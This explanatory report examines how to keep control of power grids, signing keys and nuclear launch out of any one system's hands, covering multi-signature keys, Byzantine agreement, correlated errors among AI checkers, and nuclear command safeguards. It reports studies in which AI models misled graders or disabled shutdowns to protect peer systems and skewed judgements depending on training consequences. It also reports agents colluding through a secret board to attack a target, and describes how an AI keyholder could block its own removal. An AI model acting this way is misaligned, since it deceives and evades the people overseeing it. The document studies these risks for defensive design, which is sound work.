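If the three keyholders are copies of one AI model, the scheme is no safer than a single key, because anyone who controls the model can sign for all three. Even if the models are different, whoever manages the agents' servers may be able to use their keys without involving the models.

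An agent can also have more influence than its one key gives it. If it writes the summary that the other four keyholders read before they sign, it can mislead them as the altered web page misled Bybit's signers. The people should get their information some other way, or the company should have a system that holds no key write the summaries.

A company might prefer to require the AI's approval in addition to three human signatures. The AI could not act alone, but it could block every update, including one that removed it. Under an ordinary three-of-five rule, the other four keyholders can outvote the AI and replace its key. A company that makes the AI's approval compulsory therefore needs a way for people to overrule the AI without its signature.

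### Weaknesses in the underlying cryptography

Threshold signatures protect a key only if nobody can compute the key without the keyholders. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each company had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that the internet relies on for security. Both made the discovery during tests of unreleased AI models. Because these flaws are mathematical, the lasting remedy is to switch to different algorithms.

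The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

No discovery of this kind can break Shamir's secret sharing, because two shares out of a required three contain no information about the secret. Threshold signatures are more vulnerable, because the public key is visible to everyone and only the difficulty of a mathematical problem prevents an attacker from calculating the private key from it. An attacker who could solve that problem would not need to compromise any of the five keyholders. This would affect the odds in the same way as the false screen, but nobody outside a small group can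 estimate how likely it is.

Many threshold signatures use elliptic curves, which allow short keys. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told organisations to look for several types of cryptography in their systems, including the common 256-bit curves and a related type called pairing-based cryptography. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) infers from this warning that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. The inference is plausible but uncertain. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) notes the objection that the NSA dropped one of the curves, P-256, from its own recommendations a decade ago, so leaving it out again proves little.

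The same article finds no public paper that settles whether the problem extends to FROST and BLS, two families of signatures that groups of keyholders can use. It also raises the question of what an attacker would need besides the public key. A key that signs four times a year may be fairly safe if the attack requires a large number of signatures from one device, but rare use gives no protection if the public key is enough. The companies also did not say whether the weaknesses affect the curve used to sign Ethereum transactions, which both Ronin and Bybit depended on.

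The DNS root key is probably in a better position, because it uses an older system called RSA. Valsorda notes that the NSA did not list RSA among the types to look for, and thinks RSA might serve as a stopgap. Head Topics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography* cites an unnamed source who told NBC News that the flaws did not affect RSA. But it also quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that RSA was affected. A quick change at the root would be difficult in any case. Root.cz's *Výzvy při nasazení postkvantových algoritmů v DNSSEC* reports that post-quantum signatures for DNS are still in testing, partly because they are longer and can exceed the usual size limits on DNS messages.

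Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was not told the details either. Its engineers assume that well-resourced states may now be able to break at least one widely used cryptographic system, which would put high-value targets at risk first. A key that controls a national grid's software would be such a target. Until everyone has changed algorithms, the people at the two companies and in the US government who know the methods may also be able to bypass some threshold signatures when others cannot.

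An advantage of separate signatures over a single threshold signature is that the keyholders can use different algorithms. Suppose two of the grid's five keys use elliptic curves and three use a post-quantum standard. An attacker who could break elliptic-curve signatures could forge two signatures but would still need a third. With a threshold signature, all five keyholders share one public key, so an attacker who breaks its algorithm can forge the signature without any of them.

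Changing the algorithm may also mean replacing the equipment. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the NSA's warning that the parts of a device that check its built-in software may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. If the example grid's controllers have this problem, the company will have to replace them in all 12 substations, however many people must sign an update.

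## Requiring several independent AI systems to agree

Nobody has time to check every switching command on a grid, so a company may want AI systems to do some of the checking. If several systems have to agree before a breaker opens, one faulty or captured system cannot open it alone. Computer scientists worked out more than forty years ago how machines can reach agreement even when some of them send false messages. Preventing the uncompromised systems from all making the same mistake is much harder.

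### Four machines to survive one liar

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends the others an order, but any general, including the commander, may be a traitor. The loyal generals must all follow the same order, which must be the commander's if the commander is loyal.

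Suppose three machines guard a substation on the example grid. Machine A reads the current on a line and sends B and C either "open" or "hold". B receives "open" from A, but C reports that A sent "hold". B cannot tell whether C's report is false or A sent two different messages. Because B must follow A when A is sound, it must follow A in both cases. The same reasoning applies to C. A faulty A can therefore send "open" to B and "hold" to C, and the two sound machines will do different things. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that no procedure lets three machines avoid this problem.

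Adding a fourth machine, D, solves the problem. A sends its message to B, C and D, each of those three passes on what it heard to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three values it has received. If D is faulty and A said "open", B and C each receive "open" at least twice. If A is faulty and said "open" to B and C but "hold" to D, all three receive "open" twice and "hold" once, so they still act alike.

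In general, n machines can tolerate f faulty ones only if n ≥ 3f + 1. Four machines can tolerate one faulty machine, and seven can tolerate two. Six machines are too few to tolerate two. If six were enough, three computers could run two of the machines each, and one faulty computer would spoil only two machines. Three computers could then tolerate one faulty computer, which is impossible.

Seven machines also need an extra round, in which each one reports what the others reported to it. The number of messages per decision rises from 9 to 156.

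Digital signatures reduce the number of machines needed for agreement, because a machine cannot misreport a message that another machine has signed. Pease and colleagues showed that 2f + 1 machines are then enough to tolerate f faulty ones, so three machines can tolerate one fault. A company that relied on signatures to use three machines instead of four would lose this protection if someone learned to forge them, perhaps through the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026.

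These methods guarantee only that the working machines agree. Lamport and colleagues point out that if the input is wrong, all the machines will use the same wrong value, so an important reading needs several sensors. Each substation's controller should also count the checkers' answers itself. If one program in the control centre counts them for every substation, an intruder or chief executive who controls that program can ignore the checkers.

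### Seven copies of one model

If all seven machines run the same AI model, one flaw or secret loyalty makes all seven faulty at once, but the design can tolerate only two faulty machines. Running seventy copies of that model instead of seven would be no safer. The table shows the effect of one faulty model when the company spreads its seven machines over more models.

| Machines running each model | Faulty machines in the worst case | Within the limit of two? |
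|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | No |
| 4, 3 | 4 | No |
| 3, 2, 2 | 3 | No |
| 2, 2, 2, 1 | 2 | Yes |

Without signatures, a system needs at least four different models to tolerate one bad model, no matter how many machines the company buys. Four are enough only if the other three do not share the bad model's flaw.

### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

Long before language models, engineers built safety systems that run several programs, written by separate teams, and follow the majority. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

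Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. Eight programs failed together on each of two tests.

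Different programmers had made the same mistakes. For example, more than one had tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting 180 degrees. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer had made several of them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people tend to go wrong in the same places.

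Knight and Leveson tested only one small problem. They concluded that the gain from using multiple versions may be smaller than the theory predicts, not that multiple versions are useless. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

AI-written programs show the same pattern. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) used 12 language models to solve 224 programming problems. Majority voting improved results less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently, and no group of models beat the best single model. Programs from different models still shared fewer failures than programs from the same model.

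### What shared errors do to a vote

Suppose three AI systems check each switching request, and each wrongly approves 5% of the dangerous ones. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.05³. A majority of the three would therefore approve about 0.7% of dangerous requests.

If the second checker repeats the first one's error six times in ten, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%, of dangerous requests. Two votes are a majority, so even a perfect third checker cannot stop these. If the third checker's errors are independent of the other two's, the majority is wrong on about 3.2% of dangerous requests.

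| Approvals needed | Dangerous requests approved, independent errors | Dangerous requests approved, shared errors | Safe requests blocked, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 0.15% | 14% |

The last column assumes that each checker wrongly blocks 5% of safe requests. Requiring all three to approve is much safer than a majority vote, but it would block about one safe request in seven. That rate may be acceptable for software updates, but not for urgent switching.

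An attacker can also keep trying. If the checkers' errors were independent, an attacker would need about 96 different dangerous requests for an even chance of getting one past the majority, compared with 22 if the errors were shared. An attacker who already knew of a blind spot that two checkers shared would need only one request.

### How often language models err together

The largest study of this question, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared more than 350 models. It used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on another. Twenty models also rated how well the résumé matched the job description in each of 1,800 pairs.

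On the 71-model leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. The remaining mistakes may therefore become more alike as models improve.

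The study's 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This differs from the six in ten in the worked example, which is the chance that the second model is wrong when the first is.

Studies from 2026 mostly suggest that different AI systems tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. The correlation for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

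Averaging n estimates whose errors have correlation r is about as accurate as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.77, estimates from three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 among 15 small models making rough numerical estimates, so 30 estimates from different models would be worth only 1.65 independent ones. Larger models might do better or worse on such questions, but Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to expect them to do better.

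Disagreement among AI systems may be more useful than a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If a company let any one checker pause a request until a person had reviewed it, very few errors would get past all of them. But there would be many false alarms, since 15 checkers will rarely all agree.

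Some older systems already use disagreement this way. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red if its two programs gave different results. A grid has no equivalent setting that is safe in every situation, so its operators would have to decide in advance what each breaker should do when the checkers disagree.

### Buying from several vendors

Coming from different developers is weak evidence that two models make different mistakes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors were Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, which belong to separate families. A second checker helped most when its errors differed most from the first one's, whatever its family. The experiment tested only six arrangements of models, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that using AI judges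 from different families did not consistently add variety. Retraining the same base model from a different random starting point helped very little.

The reason may be that developers train their models on much the same material. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) notes that models with similar training data or designs tend to share errors. Shared training data is also a security problem, because someone might mislead several companies' models at once by planting false material about a type of breaker on public websites.

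Buying from several vendors still helps protect against secret loyalties, a benefit that these studies do not measure. A faction inside one AI company could train a secret loyalty into that company's model but could not normally alter a rival's. For the same reason, Forethought proposes that governments buy military AI from several providers. The protection is weaker if the models depend on the same cloud service or update server.

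A grid company can make its checkers more varied by including one that isn't a language model, such as an ordinary power-flow program, which calculates the current on every line after a proposed switching operation. The program can have bugs and will accept false sensor readings, but it isn't trained on internet data as the language models are, so it is unlikely to fail on the same requests for the same reasons.

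### Whether AI systems shield one another

Checkers that make different mistakes could still deliberately help one another. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models tasks, such as grading another AI system's work, where doing the task faithfully would get the other system shut down. All eight sometimes protected the other system without being told to, for example by giving misleading results or disabling the shutdown, and the rates reached 99% in some conditions. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 refused such tasks openly, while the other models he describes tended to act covertly.

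A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, found the same tendency in five of the models, although the rates for one of them differed by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers also replaced the AI system with a human employee who would lose their job, and the four models in that test protected the human about as much. This suggests a general reluctance to harm a colleague more than loyalty between machines. Either motive is a problem for a grid company, because the checker's report is still false.

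An AI checker's answer can also depend on what it knows about how that answer will be used. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges whether a Claude model had followed its operator's instructions. The model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct answer was always "no". When the prompt said that a "no" would help train future models not to refuse, five Claude models gave the wrong answer in 62% to 86% of trials. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74% to 3% when the prompt reversed this consequence.

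Models from other companies gave the wrong answer in only 1% to 14% of the same trials. This is limited evidence for mixing vendors, because Lynch and colleagues had picked cases that Claude models tend to care about, and other companies' models might behave the same way over other issues. A stricter definition of the correct answer cut Claude Mythos Preview's rate of wrong answers from 86% to 7%. A grid company could therefore ask its checkers narrow factual questions, such as whether a switching operation would overload a line, without telling them what will happen to the agent that proposed it.

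AI agents have also coordinated on a large scale without permission. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that in the OpenAI test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents found one another on a secret message board and about 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, also describes the board as unsanctioned. These agents were attacking a shared target, not checking one another, so the incident does not prove that a checker would cover for an agent. But it is a good reason to block every channel between AI systems that the checking does not need.

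AI agents can sometimes coordinate without exchanging messages, by watching what the others do. In simulated markets, pricing agents may keep prices high without any explicit agreement. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that mixing different models does not reliably prevent this, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that a smaller model may follow a larger one's prices. But pricing agents gain from cooperating, while a checker on a grid normally gains nothing by approving a bad request.

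Other results are more reassuring. *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs* had three models review others and found no favouritism towards models from their own country. *Self-Attribution Bias* found that models can judge their own actions too leniently, but considers deliberate collusion a very unlikely cause. This leniency is still a reason not to let an agent, or a copy of it, be the only checker of the agent's proposals.

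### When another guard makes things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could reduce security, for three reasons:

- An extra guard may be the insider who helps the attackers. Similarly, an extra aircraft engine protects against engine failure but adds another engine that could catch fire and destroy the aircraft.
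- Guards may work less carefully if they expect their colleagues to notice a problem.
- Managers who feel safer may take more risks.

Guards sometimes turn on the people they protect. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes a man whose chief guard assassinated him in 2011 after working for his family for seven years.

Critics mostly disputed the size of these effects. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined Sagan's illustration of careless guards, in which a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack and each extra guard lowers everyone's chance by 15 percentage points. Two guards would then stop 84% of attacks, but six would stop none. Bunn showed that this result depends heavily on subtracting a fixed amount for each extra guard. If each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's chance by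 0.85, five guards stop about 92% of attacks, ten stop about 85% and fifteen stop about 70%. The share keeps falling gradually as guards are added but never reaches zero. If the multiplier is 0.95, the share of attacks stopped rises to nearly 100% and stays there.

Bunn added that a larger force can more easily follow the two-person rule and survive one traitor. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated the argument and found support for two of Sagan's three reasons. In the simulation, insiders could make security worse, while careless guards mainly wasted effort and worsened the insider problem. Because he built the simulation largely from Sagan's hypotheses, it shows that they are consistent but provides little evidence about real guards.

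The danger from insiders also applies to AI checkers. If each checker has a 1% chance per year of giving an intruder a way into the control network, ten checkers raise the risk to almost 10%. The company can avoid most of this risk by allowing checkers only to receive requests and return answers. Carelessness is more likely among the human operators, who may not look closely at a request that three AI systems have approved. The company might also respond to the extra checks by giving its AI agent control of more substations, which is the kind of risk-taking Sagan had in mind.

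Bunn recommended that decisions about guard numbers consider such effects, along with data from the mock attacks already required at American nuclear sites. A grid company can test its checkers much more cheaply by slipping dangerous requests among ordinary ones and counting how often enough checkers approve a dangerous request for it to go through. If about 3,000 realistic dangerous requests produce no such joint failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate for requests of that kind is below 1 in 1,000.

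Testing cannot establish much lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can show that separately written programs fail independently at the extremely low rates life-critical systems require. To establish a rate of 1 in 10 million, the grid company would need about 30 million test requests, and an attacker might still think of a request unlike any of them.

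## Keeping nuclear launch out of any one system's hands

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 might be acceptable for switching requests on a power grid, but a single wrongful nuclear launch could start a war that kills millions. Testers also cannot estimate the failure rate by counting wrongful launches, because they have to prevent the first one. Nuclear-armed states therefore rely on codes, locks and divided duties.

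In the United States, these safeguards are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, equipment and procedures that the president uses to give nuclear orders and the armed forces use to carry them out. The safeguards protect well against a crew, a thief or a computer acting alone, but they offer almost no protection against a president who does so.

### Always and never

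*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes an "always/never" requirement for American nuclear forces. The forces must always be able to carry out the president's order, even under attack, and nobody must ever be able to launch or detonate a weapon by accident or without that order.

Preventing wrongful launches conflicts with ensuring that legitimate launch orders can be carried out. A coded lock keeps out a thief, but it stops a legitimate crew if the code does not arrive. Letting a second commander launch after an attack on the capital makes retaliation more certain, but it adds a person who might launch wrongly.

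### From the president to the weapon

Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, and the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, describe the main steps of a launch in general terms:

1. Satellites or radars report a possible attack, and the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary and senior officers. A president who wanted to strike first would not need a warning.
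2. A military aide brings the "football", a briefcase containing war plans and communication equipment, and the president chooses a plan.
3. The president proves their identity to the Pentagon with codes from a card known as the "biscuit".
4. The Pentagon and Strategic Command, which is in charge of the nuclear forces, turn the order into a short encrypted message. They send it by several routes, including radio signals that can reach submerged submarines.
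5. Crews compare the message with sealed codes they already hold, to check that it is genuine.
6. At least two people act together to launch.

Land-based missiles have a further safeguard. Each squadron has 50 missiles and five underground launch control centres, each crewed by two officers. A launch normally needs "votes" from two centres, so the two officers in one centre could not start a war on their own.

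Suppose each officer has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being willing to launch without orders, and the chances are independent. If one crew could launch alone, the squadron's yearly risk would be about 1 in 200,000. Requiring two crews reduces it to about 1 in 100 billion. But suppose there is also a 1 in a million chance that somebody sends a false order that passes every check. All five crews would obey that order, and it would account for nearly all the remaining risk.

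The last safeguard is the permissive action link, a coded lock built into most American nuclear weapons. The weapon stays inert until someone enters a code kept elsewhere. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe, partly because allied forces held some of them and might have tried to use them.

A faction might also try to seize a weapon. In April 1961, French generals attempted a coup in Algiers while France had a nuclear device ready for testing in the Algerian desert. France detonated the device on 25 April, and historians still debate whether the government hurried the test to keep the device from the generals. A coded lock would have made the device much less useful to them.

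The table shows whom each safeguard stops.

| Safeguard | Rogue crew | Thief | Hacked computer | President |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's identity codes | No | No | Yes, unless it has the codes | No |
| Sealed codes held by crews | No | No | Yes, unless it has the codes | No |
| Two-person rule | One member, but not both | A lone insider | Yes, if people must act by hand | No |
| Votes from two centres | One crew, but not two | No | Yes, if it controls only one centre | No |
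| Permissive action link | Yes, without the code | Yes, without the code | Yes, without the code | No |

A code protects a weapon only if the people in charge are willing to keep it secret. Bruce Blair, who served as a missile launch officer in the early 1970s, later wrote that the Air Force had set the launch code for its land-based missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a wartime order. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, commanders accepted weaker protection against unauthorized launch to be surer that an authorized launch would go ahead.

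### One person at the top

Every entry in the table's last column is "no" because the safeguards check whether an order came from the president, so a president's own order passes. The Congressional Research Service explains that the president does not need agreement from Congress or military leaders to order a nuclear launch, and that neither can overrule the order.

Presidential control of nuclear weapons began as a restriction on the armed forces. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how the army's leaders drafted and approved the July 1945 order to drop atomic bombs on Japan, with little involvement from President Truman. After the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ruled that nobody could use another atomic bomb without his express order. The National Security Council made presidential control formal policy in 1948, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024.

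During a launch, the president comes very close to sole control. The forces carry out the order (command), and nobody else has the authority to block it (exclusion). The president's control is less resistant to removal, because Congress can remove a president, and the vice president and cabinet can declare a president unfit. But both procedures would probably take longer than a launch.

A president's authority to order a nuclear launch is legitimate, so a president is not a faction. But a faction that included the president could order a launch without stealing a code or hacking a computer.

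Officers must refuse an illegal order, which gives them some power to resist. An order might be illegal if, for example, the strike would do far more harm to civilians than its military purpose could justify. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to discussion and a changed order more often than to a refusal. The crews who turn the keys know even less about the reasons for a launch. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him.

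### The argument over a second approval

The main argument for sole authority is speed. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in about half that time. Some analysts estimate that, after the other steps, the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide. Blair told Ideastream Public Media (2017) that the designers built the system to react quickly and bypass almost everyone.

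Critics reply that the president does not have to decide so fast. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, no rule requires a launch when sensors report incoming missiles, and American forces could absorb a first attack and still retaliate. Submarines at sea are especially likely to survive. Defenders of the current system answer that the option of a quick launch helps deter an attack, even if no president ever uses it.

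Speed is a much weaker argument when the United States is considering using nuclear weapons first, because a president planning a first strike may have days to consult. The country has never ruled out first use, and several bills introduced in Congress in 2025 and 2026 address it. One would restrict first use, and another would require the defence secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order if war has not been declared.

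Such a law might face a constitutional challenge. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) explains that most legal experts think Congress decides how the armed forces are organised and equipped, while the president makes tactical decisions. The line between these powers is not always clear, and a rule about who must approve a launch could fall on either side.

Requiring a second official's approval could also block a launch the country needs, because that official may be out of reach. Letting any one of several officials consent would help, but an attack on Washington might make all of them unreachable, so the rule would need an exception for retaliation.

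Which officials share launch authority matters as much as how many do. A defence secretary is a weak check on the president, who appoints and can dismiss them. A congressional leader would be more independent, but might refuse for political reasons. Knight-Boyle cites a poll in which 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority, but this does not settle who should share it.

The case for a second approval is strong for first use, where delay does little harm and a mistake could start a nuclear war. It is much weaker for retaliation during an attack. A rule limited to first use would still let a president launch alone in the mistaken belief that an attack was under way.

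### The flight from Minot

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota attached 12 cruise missiles to a B-52 bomber. The Air Force was retiring the missiles, and all of them should have had dummy warheads, but six had nuclear ones. The bomber stood at Minot overnight and flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana the next day, where it sat for hours before ground staff noticed the nuclear warheads. For about 36 hours, nobody in charge knew that six nuclear weapons were missing from storage.

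The staff who collected the missiles, the crew who loaded them and the bomber's own crew were all required to check the missiles and should have caught the mistake. The bomber's navigator looked at only one of the two groups of missiles, the one with dummy warheads. Each team seems to have relied on the one before it, the kind of carelessness Sagan had warned about.

The flight was a failure of custody. Nobody had ordered a launch, the warheads were not armed, and the bomber's crew did not know the warheads were aboard. Coded locks help in such a case because they keep working after people have lost track of a weapon.

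### The false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because he doubted that the United States would begin a war with only five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the heat of rocket engines.

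Petrov could not have launched anything, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. But he kept a false report from reaching leaders who would have had only minutes to respond. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites the incident to illustrate the danger of relying on an immature, partly automated warning system.

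Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in a million. A satellite system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. When it raises an alarm, the chance that an attack is really happening is only about 1%. If a radar system with the same error rates also reports an attack, and its errors are independent, the chance rises to about 99%. The United States therefore requires warnings from at least two different kinds of sensor.

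### Perimeter

The Soviet Union worried that an American attack would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation, so it built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how the system monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it automatically passed launch authority to the lower-ranking official who operated it.

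Perimeter was semi-automatic because a person made the final decision, but the machine controlled when that person got the authority to launch. If an AI system or a faction could have faked the signs of an attack and cut the links to Moscow, it might have transferred control of the arsenal to a few people in a bunker, who would have had little reason to doubt that the country had been destroyed.

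The United States had a related device but left the decision to people. Cortino and Murphy describe a missile, developed in 1961, that could broadcast launch orders if the normal channels failed. Chris McGuire, a former American official, explains in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Soviet leaders trusted their forces less to carry out an order, particularly after losing their top commanders. He argues that American leaders trust their crews more and would gain very little from automating the decision.

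Some American writers nevertheless want their country to have its own Dead Hand. A government might also automate its launches to threaten others. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of parliament and the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening Britain with a nuclear attack if it intervened. The results suggest that a threat can be more effective when a machine would carry it out, because the other side cannot hope that a person will decide against launching. Answers about an imaginary crisis are weak evidence of how governments would behave in a real one, but they suggest why a government might deliberately give up human control.

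### What AI does in nuclear command today

American warning systems have used computers to filter radar signals since the Cold War, and engineers are now adding machine learning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reject false missile tracks based on an object's speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for AI that would combine data from satellites, radars and other sources.

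Experts disagree about how far militaries have gone in integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) described the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to do so.

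The American effort to bring AI into nuclear systems looks too slow to call a race. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) write that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work, though some nuclear work continues, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Writers may disagree largely because they count different things as part of NC3. Outsiders cannot easily check, because governments keep the details secret.

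### Promises to keep a human in the loop

A person is "in the loop" if a weapon system cannot act without that person's approval, and "on the loop" if it can act but the person can stop it. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Trump administration reaffirmed this promise in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

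Congress adopted its own version in Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025. The section declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the way forces check that an order is genuine and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decision. In *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, another former official, interprets this as requiring not only a human decision at the top but also personal action by a commander to whom the president had delegated a launch.

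That reading would protect steps 5 and 6 of the launch sequence. If one program checked orders for every crew, an intruder who captured it could make a false order look genuine to all of them. But Section 1638 is a statement of policy and does not specify which actions a person must take or how to test whether AI had compromised a safeguard.

International promises are narrower still. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but did not mention the warnings and advice that inform that decision. Britain, France, Russia, India and Pakistan have also endorsed some form of human control, but the nuclear-armed states have not agreed on what it means.

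Xi met President Trump in September 2026. The Chinese account of the meeting affirmed that people must keep AI under control, while the American account announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these measures include no way to enforce or verify them.

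### How advice can shape a human decision

A president could make every formal launch decision and still have little real control over the outcome. Someone has to choose which reports the president sees, how certain they sound and which response options the president is offered. If an AI system makes those choices, its errors or hidden aims can affect the decision without anyone breaking the rule that a human must make it.

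The president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch makes deception more dangerous. A party that wanted a launch could try to convince the president that an attack was under way, instead of trying to defeat the codes, the crews and the locks. If the president then ordered a launch, every later safeguard would work as intended without stopping it, because the crews check only that the order is genuine.

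AI could also undo the protection of using two kinds of sensor. In the earlier example, matching reports from a satellite and a radar meant a 99% chance that the attack was real. Suppose one AI program combines the two feeds, and on one day in 100,000 it wrongly shows both as reporting an attack. The chance that matching reports mean a real attack then falls to about 9%. An operator might catch the error, but only if they can still see the two original feeds and not just the program's summary.

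People under pressure tend to trust a machine's conclusion over their own judgement, which researchers call automation bias. Hays warns that human oversight often fails when time is short and the system is complex. His example is the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. The case is therefore better evidence of the effects of time pressure than of automation bias.

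Advice influenced by AI can reach the president from outside the nuclear system as well. Shanahan points out that an analyst might use a language model to summarise ordinary intelligence, and that the summary might later become part of a nuclear assessment. The president's advisers might not know that AI was involved. AI can also affect who takes part in a decision. Hays lists the risk that software rerouting messages around damaged links could leave out a key official, which would shift authority to others without anyone choosing this.

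Language models may be poor advisers in a nuclear crisis. Su and colleagues note that there have been too few such crises to provide much training data, and that several studies found models escalating simulated conflicts. McGuire says models have used nuclear weapons in war games more readily than people do. But Vaddi cautions that the results depend on what a game is designed to test, and newer models may behave differently.

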